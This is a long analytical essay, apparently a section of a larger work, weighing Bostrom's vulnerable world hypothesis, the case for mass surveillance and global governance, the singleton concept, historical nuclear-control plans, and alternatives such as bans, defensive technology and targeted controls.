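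The Aeon article by Bostrom and van der Merwe is more careful than the TED conversation. They repeated that the truth of the hypothesis was an open question and that they offered "no judgment" on the balance of arguments. They were also franker in some places than Bostrom had been in the journal. They moved his explanation of the Orwellian names from a note into the main text, left out the claim that the system might pay for itself, and admitted that "none of this seems very appealing". The journal paper and the Aeon article both discuss a policy of locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but only the Aeon article uses the words "civil rights violations".

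Other changes made the case for surveillance sound stronger. Bostrom had written that a system might be highly effective and "somewhat resistant" to misuse, and the Aeon version drops "somewhat". It also cuts the reference to safeguards other than surveillance from the passage about a biological weapon that could kill billions.

The most significant change is in the closing advice. In the paper, fundamental changes to policing or global governance "may be the only way to achieve a general ability" to protect civilisation. In Aeon, they "might be the only way to stabilise our civilisation" against new technologies. Omitting "general" makes the claim much stronger. It also fits poorly with the essay's preceding paragraph, where Bostrom and van der Merwe recommend narrower measures that would also give some protection.

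### Bostrom's reply and the press reports

Soon after the TED conversation, Bostrom told Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but "observes" what makes the world order vulnerable and what a general remedy would require, including mass surveillance. Cherwell nevertheless reported that he had "argued in favour of mass surveillance" and had suggested that "we implement" a system of freedom tags. In the TED transcript, he only invites people to imagine such a system.

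Bostrom's reply is correct if arguing for something means concluding that people should do it. But he did more in the paper than "observes" suggests. He wrote that his argument "favors certain specific forms" of stronger government power, and he called his analysis an additional reason for developing them. This is still an argument for them, though an incomplete one, and the word "exactly" in his reply allows for that.

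The technology news site Futurism made a similar mistake when it referred to surveillance of "the kind Bostrom is proposing". It more fairly reported that, if the choice were between constant monitoring and the end of civilisation, Bostrom seemed to prefer the monitoring. That fits his remark in the paper that even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept more of it if it were "truly necessary" to prevent such destruction. But this preference has little bearing on present policy, because it applies only to people who face that choice.

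### Testing the critics and the defenders

Cremer and Kemp are right that Bostrom identified surveillance, preventive policing and global governance as a comprehensive agenda against technological dangers, but they go too far when they call extreme policing and surveillance his "preferred solution". He thought that these powers, together with global governance, would protect against more dangers than the alternatives, which doesn't mean that he preferred them. He also suggested that, in practice, it could be prudent to start with partial measures.

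Cremer and Kemp also write that both the paper and the Aeon article "feature clear policy recommendations". Both do, especially on biotechnology, but the example Cremer and Kemp take from the paper's "Policy Implications" box is poor. In their paraphrase, dealing with black balls would require worldwide surveillance. Bostrom wrote that a "general capacity" to deal with them would require it, and his next point was that more targeted steps could give partial protection. Their other example, the closing advice from Aeon, is an exact quotation, and Bostrom and van der Merwe themselves left the qualification out of it.

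Cremer and Kemp make a more serious error, which makes surveillance look like the only option Bostrom left open. They say he dismissed discontinuing "certain technological developments" as "hardly realistic" and extremely costly. In the Aeon article, those descriptions apply to "ceasing all technological development". Bostrom supported stopping or slowing particular lines of work, including research into enriching uranium with lasers.

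The security scholars Hobson and Corry (2023) made a different criticism in *Existential security*, published in *Global Policy*, the same journal as Bostrom's paper. They write that Bostrom was "advocating for the urgency of extensive exceptional measures" to guard against the conditions that make an existential threat possible. They are right that his argument concerns a standing feature of the world order, the limited power of states to control individuals and one another, rather than any particular threat. They also have a point about urgency, since he argued that waiting for a visible danger could be fatal.

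But "advocating" leaves out Bostrom's refusal to give a verdict. "Existential threat" is also too strong, because the disasters he had in mind could leave 85 per cent of humanity alive. Hobson and Corry also present the paper as a sign of where an "uncritical embrace" of security thinking may lead. That is harsh, because he listed the dangers of surveillance and warned readers that he had not weighed them, though he examined those dangers far less closely than the dangers of new technology.

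Defenders make the opposite mistake when they say that Bostrom merely analysed surveillance, or favoured it only if a black ball appears. In his general argument, the mere probability of a black ball counts in favour of surveillance today, and he argued that it might be necessary to build the system before anyone knew whether a black ball existed. The defenders' description does fit his passage about delinquent states, which depends on the existence of a terrible weapon.

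## Is the idea of a singleton a call for world government?

Bostrom said general protection would require both surveillance and global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate, which sounds much like a world government. He had written earlier about the "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a world republic, a world tyranny or some order without a government, and he did not call for one. The 2019 paper goes further, because it gives a reason to favour a power that could overrule any state, even if that power is one dominant country.

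### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The agency at the top of a singleton can at least prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. The United Nations has neither power, because the permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against themselves and the organisation depends on money that states choose to pay.

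Some of Bostrom's examples of a singleton are world governments in the ordinary sense, such as a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. Another is a friendly superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans. It might enforce only a few background conditions, such as basic security, and do so discreetly enough that people hardly noticed it in daily life.

Other examples have no ruler. All advanced cultures might come to share the same basic values, and Bostrom counted those values and the people who hold them as an "agency" in his broad sense. Or a moral code might spread by enforcing itself, if it requires followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can check who else does, outsiders gain by joining, until everyone has joined. If the code is detailed enough to coordinate the behaviour of the whole world,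 the result is a singleton.

A world government that ruled only the Earth would also not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. A singleton does not have to make everyone alike. Bostrom compared it to a liberal democracy, in which citizens pursue their own goals under a common authority and can choose who runs it.

A concept this broad is less alarming than "world government", but it is also less informative. Bostrom wrote that all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, meaning problems that everyone would be better off solving but that nobody can solve alone. This is nearly true by definition. A real world government might inherit civil wars, secession movements and terrorism from the states it replaced. If it could not control them, it would not be a singleton, so the definition cannot show that any institution people might actually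 build would solve global coordination problems.

### A prediction without a date

The singleton hypothesis is the separate claim that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called this an open question but thought it "more likely true than not". This is a prediction, and it doesn't imply that he wanted a singleton to form.

His main evidence was a long trend towards larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international organisations. He also thought that better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and artificial intelligence could make a singleton easier to create, while cryptography could make a centralised one harder. A group with a decisive lead in artificial intelligence might use it to stop everyone else from catching up. A catastrophe could also build support for one, as the world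 wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations.

The trend is weaker evidence than it looks. Empires have broken up as well as grown, and the number of UN member states has risen from 51 in 1945 to 193. Those states do belong to more international bodies than before, which fits Bostrom's account, but they can leave or ignore most of them. Kenneth Silber, in Splice Today's *A Future World Order* (2024), doubts the prediction because space colonies, genetic engineering and AI may produce societies too different for any single system to absorb. The hypothesis also has no deadline, so a few more centuries of independent states would not refute it.

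The prediction can still influence what people favour. Anyone who expects a singleton to form eventually has reason to ask which kind to build, whereas someone who thinks it unlikely can simply oppose it. Bostrom wrote, however, that "enlightened resistance" might make a singleton less likely if its costs and risks outweighed its benefits.

### The case for and against

Bostrom wrote that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral". He gave one reason for favouring the development of a singleton "of a good type", which is that it could solve problems that may be unsolvable while many independent powers share the top level. He listed four:

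- Arms races are expensive even when they do not end in war, and future weapons could cause extinction.
- Rival colonists might burn up the resources of space in a race to settle it, as a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts.
- A state, an elite or one person might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the wealth.
- Competition might push human evolution towards a terrible result, which a singleton could prevent by changing which traits succeed.

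The third problem is awkward because whoever gained such a lead might also form a singleton. Bostrom answered that a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. This is an argument for acting early, much like the one he later made about surveillance.

The main disadvantage of a singleton is that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad. When a single state adopts a ruinous system, other states can overtake it or intervene, some of its people can leave, foreign inventions can reach it, and the example of more successful societies can inspire reform or revolution. During the Cold War, for example, East Germans could compare their lives with those of West Germans, and millions moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Under a bad singleton, people would have no other society to compare with their own or move to.

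Opponents of world government also stress this loss. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* warns that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet", and Caplan opposes world government partly out of the same fear. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies within itself. That would help only while the singleton stayed good, because a bad one could abolish them.

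He also said that some singletons would add layers of inefficient bureaucracy, and that trying to create one by force could be dangerous while opponents still had significant power. He added that trying to prevent one could sometimes be dangerous too. A singleton might also last forever if surveillance and mind control let it suppress every internal challenge. *Singleton*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly says that one world government would improve safety against most large existential risks, but that a stable tyranny would itself be such a risk.

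Bostrom's note contains a reason to want a good singleton and a reason to fear a bad one, but he did not estimate which a real attempt would be more likely to produce. Without that estimate, his list of advantages is not enough to justify recommending that anyone build one.

### Kant's fear of despotism

The idea of a universal state is centuries older than existential risk research. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) traces it to the classical period and names Dante, who saw world government as a kind of utopia, and Hugo Grotius, often regarded as the founder of international law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, critics have disputed whether a common global authority is feasible, desirable or necessary. An older version of that entry describes Rousseau's worry that creating a world government might do more harm than the finished government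 could make up for.

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known warning in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wrote that laws "progressively lose their vigor" as a government's range expands, and that a "soulless despotism" destroys the seed of good and finally decays into anarchy. Scholars disagree about what he was rejecting. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), argues that he opposed only a world state formed by violence. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* replies that a violent origin would not by itself make a state despotic, since Kant conceded that civil society usually began with violence.

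The answer affects how far his warning applies to Bostrom's singleton. On Kleingeld's reading, it applies to a superpower that conquers or coerces the rest of the world, but perhaps not to a republic that states join freely. If the danger lies in size, the warning applies to both.

Kant also expected an oversized government to weaken and collapse. Bostrom thought future technology might make such a government permanent, in which case the decay Kant feared would no longer end the despotism.

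### One world or none

The atomic bomb made world government seem urgent. In 1946 a group of scientists and other writers, including Einstein and Szilard, published a book of essays whose title, *One World or None*, presented a choice between political unity and destruction. Bostrom considered a similar choice in 2019, when he wrote that people who value living in a sovereign state might reasonably prefer a world government if the alternative were something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust.

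Eighty years later, the world has had neither a world government nor a nuclear war. The lack of a world government did not quickly lead to destruction, but this is weak evidence that the danger was small. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would still have been about 45 per cent.

Governments did consider international control of the bomb. Campbell Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, describes how the Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 proposed international inspection and the gradual transfer of American atomic materials, facilities and knowledge to a United Nations commission. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States still held its bombs. American leaders also feared, especially after Soviet atomic spies were exposed, that they might give up the bomb and then find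 that Moscow had secretly built one.

President Truman then asked the financier Bernard Baruch to draw up a new plan. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would hand over nothing until a full inspection system was in place, and no country could veto Security Council action against a violator. American officials knew that the Soviet Union had an atomic project, and Stalin knew that they knew, so accepting the plan would have invited punishment. The Soviet Union abstained in the final vote. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned that even a "99% guarantee" against cheating was not good enough.

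Craig concludes that neither side would have disarmed under anything weaker than an authoritative world government. He favours what he calls a Weberian world state, after the sociologist Max Weber, which would take possession of all nuclear weapons and stop anyone from building more. But he thinks states will refuse to join such a government if one of them effectively controls it, as the United States would have in 1946.

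### Deudney's alternative

The political scientist Daniel Deudney agrees that nuclear weapons are incompatible with the present system of independent states, but he rejects a powerful central state as the remedy. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argues for an order in which states restrain one another through arms control, shared laws and divided powers. The World Government Research Network calls him a leading theorist of world government, "specifically of limited global integration to address security threats".

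Deudney has two main objections to making a world government a Weberian state. The first is that governments kill their own people, and nobody could escape a world state that turned tyrannical. The second is that such a state is unnecessary, because a world government would have no foreign enemies. It could do without the military apparatus that countries build against outsiders, and its founders could deny it the means to oppress anyone.

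Craig replies that illiberal nuclear powers would see this order as a Pax Americana, a peace kept by American power, and would refuse to join. He also notes that no strong supranational body for arms control has emerged since the 1940s, although the danger has been clear throughout. His objection that the order isn't feasible is persuasive, but it also applies to his own proposal, since he expects the same powers to reject a world state that one country dominates.

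The mutual restraint Deudney favours might count as a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense if it could reliably stop every state from rearming. Deudney would then favour one kind of singleton while opposing a centralised world state. If a large state could still rearm, the arrangement would not be a singleton, and Craig's worry about cheating would apply again.

Deudney's second objection is less convincing against Bostrom's Type-1 dangers. Having no foreign enemies would remove one reason for a large military, but it would not remove the individuals who might release a pathogen. To stop them, a government would still need some power over its own people. Foreign enemies might also return if humanity expanded into space. Crawford's *Brightening the Skies* summarises Deudney's later book *Dark Skies* as a warning that expansion beyond Earth risks wars between planets that could destroy civilisation.

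### Global governance in the 2019 paper

Bostrom's proposal for a world facing a safe first strike resembles the 1946 plans. He wrote that the solution "becomes trivial" with effective global governance. The governing institution would order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspect as intrusively as necessary, or it could keep its own arsenal in case a state tried to rearm. The history of the Baruch Plan suggests that creating the institution is the difficult part. Bostrom acknowledged "great difficulties" but said he would discuss them only briefly.

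He used the word "singleton" only in the title of a reference. The institution he described could also have a narrower job than a full world government. It would have to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate the most dangerous technologies and manage the worst environmental problems. It would not need to set states' taxes or make them cooperate on much else. But an institution that can disarm any country is very hard for any country to resist, so it would have at least something close to the first power of a singleton and might be able to seize the second.

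In the harshest passage, Bostrom called a state "delinquent" if it lacks safeguards against a pathogen that could kill billions, even if its constitution protects privacy. He compared it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, however well it was governed in other respects. Many people would agree that a state must not let its territory become a base for attacks on others. It is disputed whether refusing to monitor citizens is a similar failure, and the comparison is plausible only if the attack cannot be prevented without monitoring or something equally reliable.

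Bostrom said that other states would have "ground for complaint", which is much less than a right to invade. But elsewhere he described global governance as an institution "capable of imposing its will on any nation". In the world he imagined, a liberal democracy that kept its privacy laws and found no other safeguard could therefore expect to be forced to comply.

His remark about superpowers does not depend on such a pathogen. He wrote that, so far as the vulnerable world hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a stabilisation scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency. In context, he was explaining that his argument does not require cooperation on ordinary issues, or necessarily the ability to stabilise the world by fully legitimate means. Saying that a dominant superpower would meet the argument's requirements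 does not amount to recommending that one take control.

The paper's conclusion is harder to read this way. Bostrom wrote that his reflections provide a pro tanto reason for "favoring a global governance regime that is capable of decisive action", and he counted a regime based on "unilateral hegemonic strength", meaning the dominance of one state, as one such regime. This is advocacy in a weak sense, because he gave a reason to favor world domination by a single country but left open whether other reasons outweigh it.

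The 2019 paper warns that a world government could be captured by a pernicious ideology, become a "single point of failure" and seem less legitimate than a national one, but it leaves out his 2005 warning about creating a singleton by force while others can still fight back. That danger is especially serious here because a bid for dominance could give rival nuclear powers a reason to strike first, which is the disaster that global governance is supposed to prevent. A note in the paper partly addresses this by saying that unilateral action requires a state with overwhelming power, in which case a weak form of global governance presumably exists already. It doesn't explain how a state could safely reach that position.

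*Planet in Peril*, a book about four existential threats, openly advocates a mature system of global governance as a long-term goal and has a chapter on what global government might look like in 2150. Bostrom, by contrast, offered no constitution, timetable or campaign for a singleton.

### Torres's case for a supersingleton

Before turning against longtermism, Torres argued for a singleton more directly than Bostrom did. In the chapter *Superintelligence and the future of governance* (2019, first published in 2018), Torres began with the spread of destructive technologies to individuals and small groups. Some scholars had proposed that states become a little "less liberal" and monitor their citizens on a large scale. Torres thought this inadequate because the same technologies were also weakening states' ability to enforce the law. The "only plausible escape" Torres could see at the time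 was a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence and founded on a new social contract.

This conclusion is stronger than Bostrom's "considerable reason in favor". It doesn't endorse a human dictatorship. Torres also made the machine's friendliness a condition, which is why the chapter urges more work on controlling advanced AI. But people living under such a machine would have no other power to turn to if its designers had made a mistake.

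Torres was more tentative in Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019), calling the High-tech Panopticon dystopian but saying that it "may still be a better option" than one global catastrophe after another. Torres then suggested a superintelligent algorithm that would govern like a philosopher king, so that people would not have to worry constantly about misuse of the data. Torres called this idea "fantastical", asked whether anyone had a better one, and allowed that new technologies might not empower attackers as much as expected. Torres also overstated Bostrom's view by reporting that Bostrom considered universal surveillance the only defence against a global catastrophe.

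Torres later changed sides. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* describes Torres as arguing against "turnkey totalitarianism" and implying that longtermism is committed to it. The change does not make the later criticism wrong, and someone who once found an argument convincing may see its dangers more clearly. But the earlier work shows that a person can reach drastic conclusions without relying on the value of the far future. In Nautilus, Torres started from Thomas Hobbes's idea that people give up some freedom in return for the state's protection, and asked what should replace the state if it could no longer protect them.

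## Is ubiquitous surveillance necessary even if dangerous technologies are coming?

Bostrom's surveillance system and Torres's supersingleton would both protect against an invention that lets a few people devastate the world, a danger nobody has yet observed. Anyone who calls either one necessary has to show that such an invention is likely enough to plan for, that people would use it, and that milder protection would leave too much risk. There is little evidence about how likely the invention is or how many people would use it. The main argument against milder protection is that it would be incomplete, which is also true of surveillance.

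### Is there evidence of a black ball?

Any estimate of the danger based on the balls drawn from the urn so far depends heavily on one's starting assumptions. Suppose humanity has made 1,000 important inventions, none of them black balls, and will make 1,000 more. Anna has no idea what share of the balls is black, so she starts by treating every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After *n* harmless draws, her probability of another *n* harmless draws is (*n* + 1) ÷ (2*n* + 1), so she should put the probability of at least one black ball in the next 1,000 at about 50 per cent. Ben starts with a 50 per cent probability that the urn holds no black balls and spreads the rest evenly across the possible shares, as Anna does. He should now put the probability of a black ball in the next 1,000 at about 0.05 per cent.

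Anna and Ben reason correctly from the same record, but their answers differ a thousandfold because they made different assumptions before the first draw. The urn model therefore cannot itself provide evidence of a black ball. The record may also be misleading, since nobody would be left to count the draws if one had killed everyone.

As the astronomer Milan Ćirković points out in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Bostrom's claim that humanity has "just been lucky" is therefore hard to test. The Cold War is the best candidate for such luck. Bostrom cites one estimate that the superpowers were more likely than not to fight a nuclear war, and President Kennedy's belief that the chance of the Cuban missile crisis causing one was between one in three and one in two. But he also notes that prominent scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the probability was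 always very low. In any case, that danger came from governments rather than private citizens.

In a 2018 blog post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson questioned the claim that small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage. He had yet to see a data series showing this for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or computer hacking. He quoted Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had plotted an index of the killing power of weapons. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon have about the same killing power per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

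This weakens the claim that the world is visibly moving towards easy mass destruction. It is much weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, because a world about to discover easy nukes would also show no trend until the discovery. Data from 2018 cannot rule out a change since then.

Nielsen gives a better reason to take the possibility seriously. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use its oxygen, so a chemist who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole desert alight. Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry. If the chemistry is right, a civilisation could live beside such a danger for a long time without suspecting it.

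One objection is that if there were an easy way to ruin the Earth, it would already have happened by chance over billions of years. Nielsen answers that natural processes combine molecules at random and have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, while a scientist who understands the subject can search directly for the dangerous ones. He also concedes that the hypothesis can't be tested in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. A run of safe inventions can't refute it, and even a disaster wouldn't prove that disaster had been nearly inevitable.

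This evidence makes it reasonable to think a black ball is possible, but not to assign it a precise probability. The strength of Bostrom's reason for surveillance is proportional to that probability, so that strength is also unknown.

### How many people would use it?

Bostrom cited no data for his guess that the apocalyptic residual exceeds one person in a million. He argued that human character varies so much that, for almost any action, some small fraction of people will choose it, whether from hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity. Some groups have had the motive. He mentioned that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and would probably have used them.

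The figure also covers people with very different aims. An extortionist or someone seeking revenge might destroy one city, and if thousands did so, civilisation would be devastated. Far fewer people would release a pathogen that would also kill their families, their followers and everyone they hoped to impress. Fewer still would succeed, because an attack also takes skill and patience. One in a million may be a fair guess for easy nukes, but it could be much too high for a weapon that kills everybody.

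Ćirković also proposes that totalitarianism creates many of the residual's members, so the group is not fixed. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, an astrophysics graduate, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković recommends work on deradicalisation and warns of a vicious circle in which growing surveillance makes a society more oppressive and so creates more people who want to destroy it. The novel makes this believable, but it is not evidence of how often it happens.

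### What would halving the residual achieve?

Bostrom estimated that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He assumed that the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is about equally likely to fall in each tenfold range, which is called a log-uniform distribution. He reasoned that if a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, the number killed is roughly as likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive.

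Let *R* be the number of people who would attack, and let the number needed lie anywhere between 1 and some maximum *M*, which is at least as large as *R*. Devastation follows if the number needed is no greater than *R*. On the log-uniform assumption,

chance of devastation = log *R* ÷ log *M*.

Halving *R* subtracts log 2 from the top of this fraction. As a share of the original risk, the reduction is

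log 2 ÷ log *R*.

With logarithms to base 10, log 2 is about 0.3. If *R* is 1,000, log *R* is 3 and halving *R* reduces the risk by 10 per cent. If *R* is a million, log *R* is 6 and halving *R* reduces the risk by 5 per cent. Bostrom's range therefore fits a residual of between a thousand and a million people. His one-in-a-million figure implies a residual of 7,700 people, for which the reduction is 7.7 per cent. To halve the risk, a residual of 10,000 would have to shrink to 100.

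Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Assumption | Reduction in risk from halving the residual |
|---|---|
| Log-uniform, with 10,000 potential attackers | 7.5% |
| Log-uniform, with 10 potential attackers | 30% |
| Every number of attackers up to the maximum is equally likely to be the number needed | 50% |
| One successful attack is enough, and devastation is 99% likely | 9% |
| One successful attack is enough, and devastation is 10% likely | 49% |

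The last two rows assume that each person's success is independent of everyone else's. If so, halving the number of attackers makes the new chance of escape the square root of the old one. A 1 per cent chance of escape becomes 10 per cent, so the risk only falls from 99 to 90 per cent. A 90 per cent chance becomes about 95 per cent, so the risk falls by nearly half, from 10 to about 5 per cent.

Bostrom's pessimism therefore applies to technologies so easy to use that someone is almost bound to succeed, but not to dangerous technologies so difficult to use that most attempts would fail. He had the easy ones in mind, since he defined a Type-1 vulnerability as one that makes devastation extremely likely. Even in the worst cases, having fewer attackers would delay the first successful attack. If attacks succeed at random moments, halving the number of attackers doubles the average wait.

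The same calculation applies to surveillance. A system that stopped nine out of ten attackers would leave 1,000 of a residual 10,000 people able to act. On the log-uniform assumption, this would cut the risk by only 25 per cent, and stopping 99 out of 100 would halve it. Bostrom recognised that policing would have to be almost perfect, but it is unfair to compare a realistic programme of deradicalisation with a perfect system of surveillance. Ćirković's vicious circle also matters less on this assumption, because doubling the residual from 10,000 would raise the risk by only 7.5 per cent. Creating new enemies would be correspondingly dangerous on the assumptions that make deradicalisation effective.

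### Bans and moratoriums

Cremer and Kemp argue that people who study existential risk give up too quickly on stopping dangerous technology. They blame technological determinism, the belief that any useful technology will eventually be developed whatever anyone decides. Bostrom preferred differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can reliably predict years ahead which inventions will be dangerous. They also ask why adjusting the pace of many connected technologies around the world should be easier than banning a few of them. They notice that scholars in the field are often willing to halt risky biological experiments but not artificial intelligence, and suspect that this reflects which technologies the scholars want rather than which ones governments could stop.

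Cremer and Kemp's historical example is weather modification. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon season to disrupt enemy supply lines. In December 1976 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention against hostile uses of such techniques, and Cremer and Kemp write that the convention seems to have curtailed further research.

The convention is weaker evidence than they suggest. It prohibits military or other hostile use of environmental modification against another member state, and only if the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), calls that condition restrictive. ICRC's *The ENMOD Convention* (2026), a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross, lists artificial hurricanes, tidal waves and changes in climate among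 the phenomena the treaty covers. The treaty bans a kind of warfare, not research. The United States had also already renounced hostile climate modification in July 1972, according to *Environmental Modification Convention*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The treaty may have reinforced a decision that the main user had already made, about a weapon that few governments considered decisive.

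The Montreal Protocol, which Bostrom's own paper mentions in a note, is a better example. Under it, countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons, useful industrial chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The agreement restricted the manufacture of these products, rather than only banning the use of a weapon in war. Bostrom counted it as a success, though he saw the failure to deal with climate change and nuclear weapons as counterexamples.

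Both treaties covered activities that governments or large companies carried out. Individuals could build an easy nuke without either, and a ban would mainly restrain people who obey the law. A ban on research might still delay the discovery of the method for years, if somebody recognised the danger early enough to know what to ban. But once the method was public, a ban without enforcement would do little to stop the apocalyptic residual.

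### Looking into the urn

Ćirković thinks researchers could find many of the dangers in advance. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, which shows what a player must invent before each new technology. Researchers would mark the branches that lead to danger, and governments could then avoid them. He compares this to repairing a car. A driver who knows nothing about engines might despair of finding the fault among thousands of parts, but a mechanic understands how the parts fit together well enough to find it.

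Bostrom's urn metaphor allows for such a map. He suggested that the balls might have different textures that give clues to their colour, and that elastic bands might join some of them, so that pulling out one drags others along. A map would make differential development more practical and answer part of Cremer and Kemp's objection. Bostrom wrote that delaying a discovery by even a month could matter if the technology brought a significant risk every month until defences were ready.

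But nobody has seen a complete set of future technologies the way a mechanic has seen many broken cars. Ćirković replies that experts have often been wrong to call things impossible. Orville Wright, for example, said that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris. This is a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that anyone can draw a reliable map of future technologies. Ćirković also holds that sceptics bear the burden of proof, which asks too much of them.

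The map could also help attackers. Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will enable someone to do harm, and notes that even assessing risks can create one. Nielsen suspects that naming a catastrophic technology can be almost enough to bring it about, because talented people then know what to look for. A detailed map of the most dangerous branches might have to stay secret, and Bostrom's argument about secrecy would then apply to it.

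### Defensive technology

Another approach is to make attacks less harmful. Better vaccines, masks and air filters could greatly reduce the deaths from a pathogen that would otherwise have killed billions. Nielsen observes that the danger of a technology depends on the protections around it. Fire, for example, is less dangerous in a society that has fire-retardant materials and firefighters. Cremer and Kemp argue that existential risk research concentrates on hazards, such as a new virus, and neglects how exposed and vulnerable people are to them.

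Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, supports defensive technology under the name "d/acc", roughly "defensive acceleration". According to Nielsen, Buterin's proposal overlaps considerably with Bostrom's but puts more emphasis on making markets reward protective inventions. Markets tend to supply too few of these because safety is partly a public good. A company that builds a system to detect outbreaks protects many people who never pay for it. Nielsen suggests new financial instruments, or a tax like a carbon tax on technologies that harm third parties. He adds that neither Buterin nor Bostrom has solved the problem of aligning profit with safety.

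Some optimists would go further and speed up invention in general, so that antidotes arrive sooner. Suppose 100 inventions remain, in random order, including one black ball and one antidote to it. If they arrive one at a time, the black ball has a 50 per cent chance of coming first. If they arrive in batches of ten, and an antidote in the same batch counts as arriving in time, that chance falls only to about 45 per cent. If the black ball did come first, greater speed would also shorten the dangerous wait for the antidote. But working on the antidote specifically would help much more than speeding up all invention.

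A vaccine also has to be manufactured, distributed and accepted almost everywhere, while an attacker may need to release a pathogen only once. Some weapons may have no adequate defence. Bostrom thought this might be true of nuclear weapons, and wrote that a world with no possible protective technology would be permanently vulnerable unless it lost the dangerous technology or changed how it was governed.

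Other dangers may involve no attacker. Ćirković lists David Manheim's "fragile world hypothesis" among the responses to Bostrom, and the title of Manheim's paper refers to complexity and systemic existential risk. If a complex economy can collapse through a chain of ordinary failures, spare capacity and backup systems would help, but using cameras worn around people's necks to look for suspects would not.

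### Targeted controls

Bostrom acknowledged that for the first several years, using a new weapon might require rare equipment or experts from one type of laboratory. Screening the few people able to use it could then meaningfully reduce the risk and give others time to prepare a more lasting defence. This matches the second row of the table, where few people could attack and removing half of them makes a real difference.

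Controls on materials can last much longer. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, thought it alarmingly simple to build a crude bomb once someone had the nuclear material. Cities have been safe from home-made nuclear bombs largely because that material is hard to produce and governments control it, which they have done without monitoring every workshop.

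Bostrom sees two weaknesses in existing controls on pathogens. Countries do not coordinate them, so an attacker can look for a place with lax rules. The controls also focus on physical samples, although information is becoming the greater concern. Governments could fix the first weakness by agreeing on common standards. The second is more serious, because if a method needs only knowledge and household goods, a government would have to watch for the activity itself.

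### General protection and acceptable protection

Bostrom replies that each of these alternatives covers only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a time. He is right, and a combination of them would still leave gaps. But surveillance would leave gaps too, so it differs from the alternatives in degree. He wrote that whether it could stop an attack would depend on how long the preparations take, how easy they are to observe, and whether officers can tell them apart from activities that nobody wants to forbid. He claimed that a state making full use of today's technology could plausibly deal with "a considerable chunk" of Type-1 dangers, and with more as the technology improved.

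The argument also has a gap, because ubiquitous surveillance could be the only way to get a general defence against black balls without being necessary for an acceptable one. A city guards against fire with building rules, smoke alarms, sprinklers and a fire brigade. These miss some fires, and a camera in every kitchen would catch a few of those. The cameras might be necessary for protection against nearly every kind of fire, but not for a level of safety that residents are content with.

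Nielsen suspects there are alternatives to Bostrom's solution, though he does not say which he finds most promising. He also asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while giving very strong guarantees of privacy and freedom. He suggests more outside oversight and dividing the work among organisations with different motives. He offers no finished design, so this is still a research question. Even so, someone who accepts the need for some kind of general monitoring need not accept the High-tech Panopticon.

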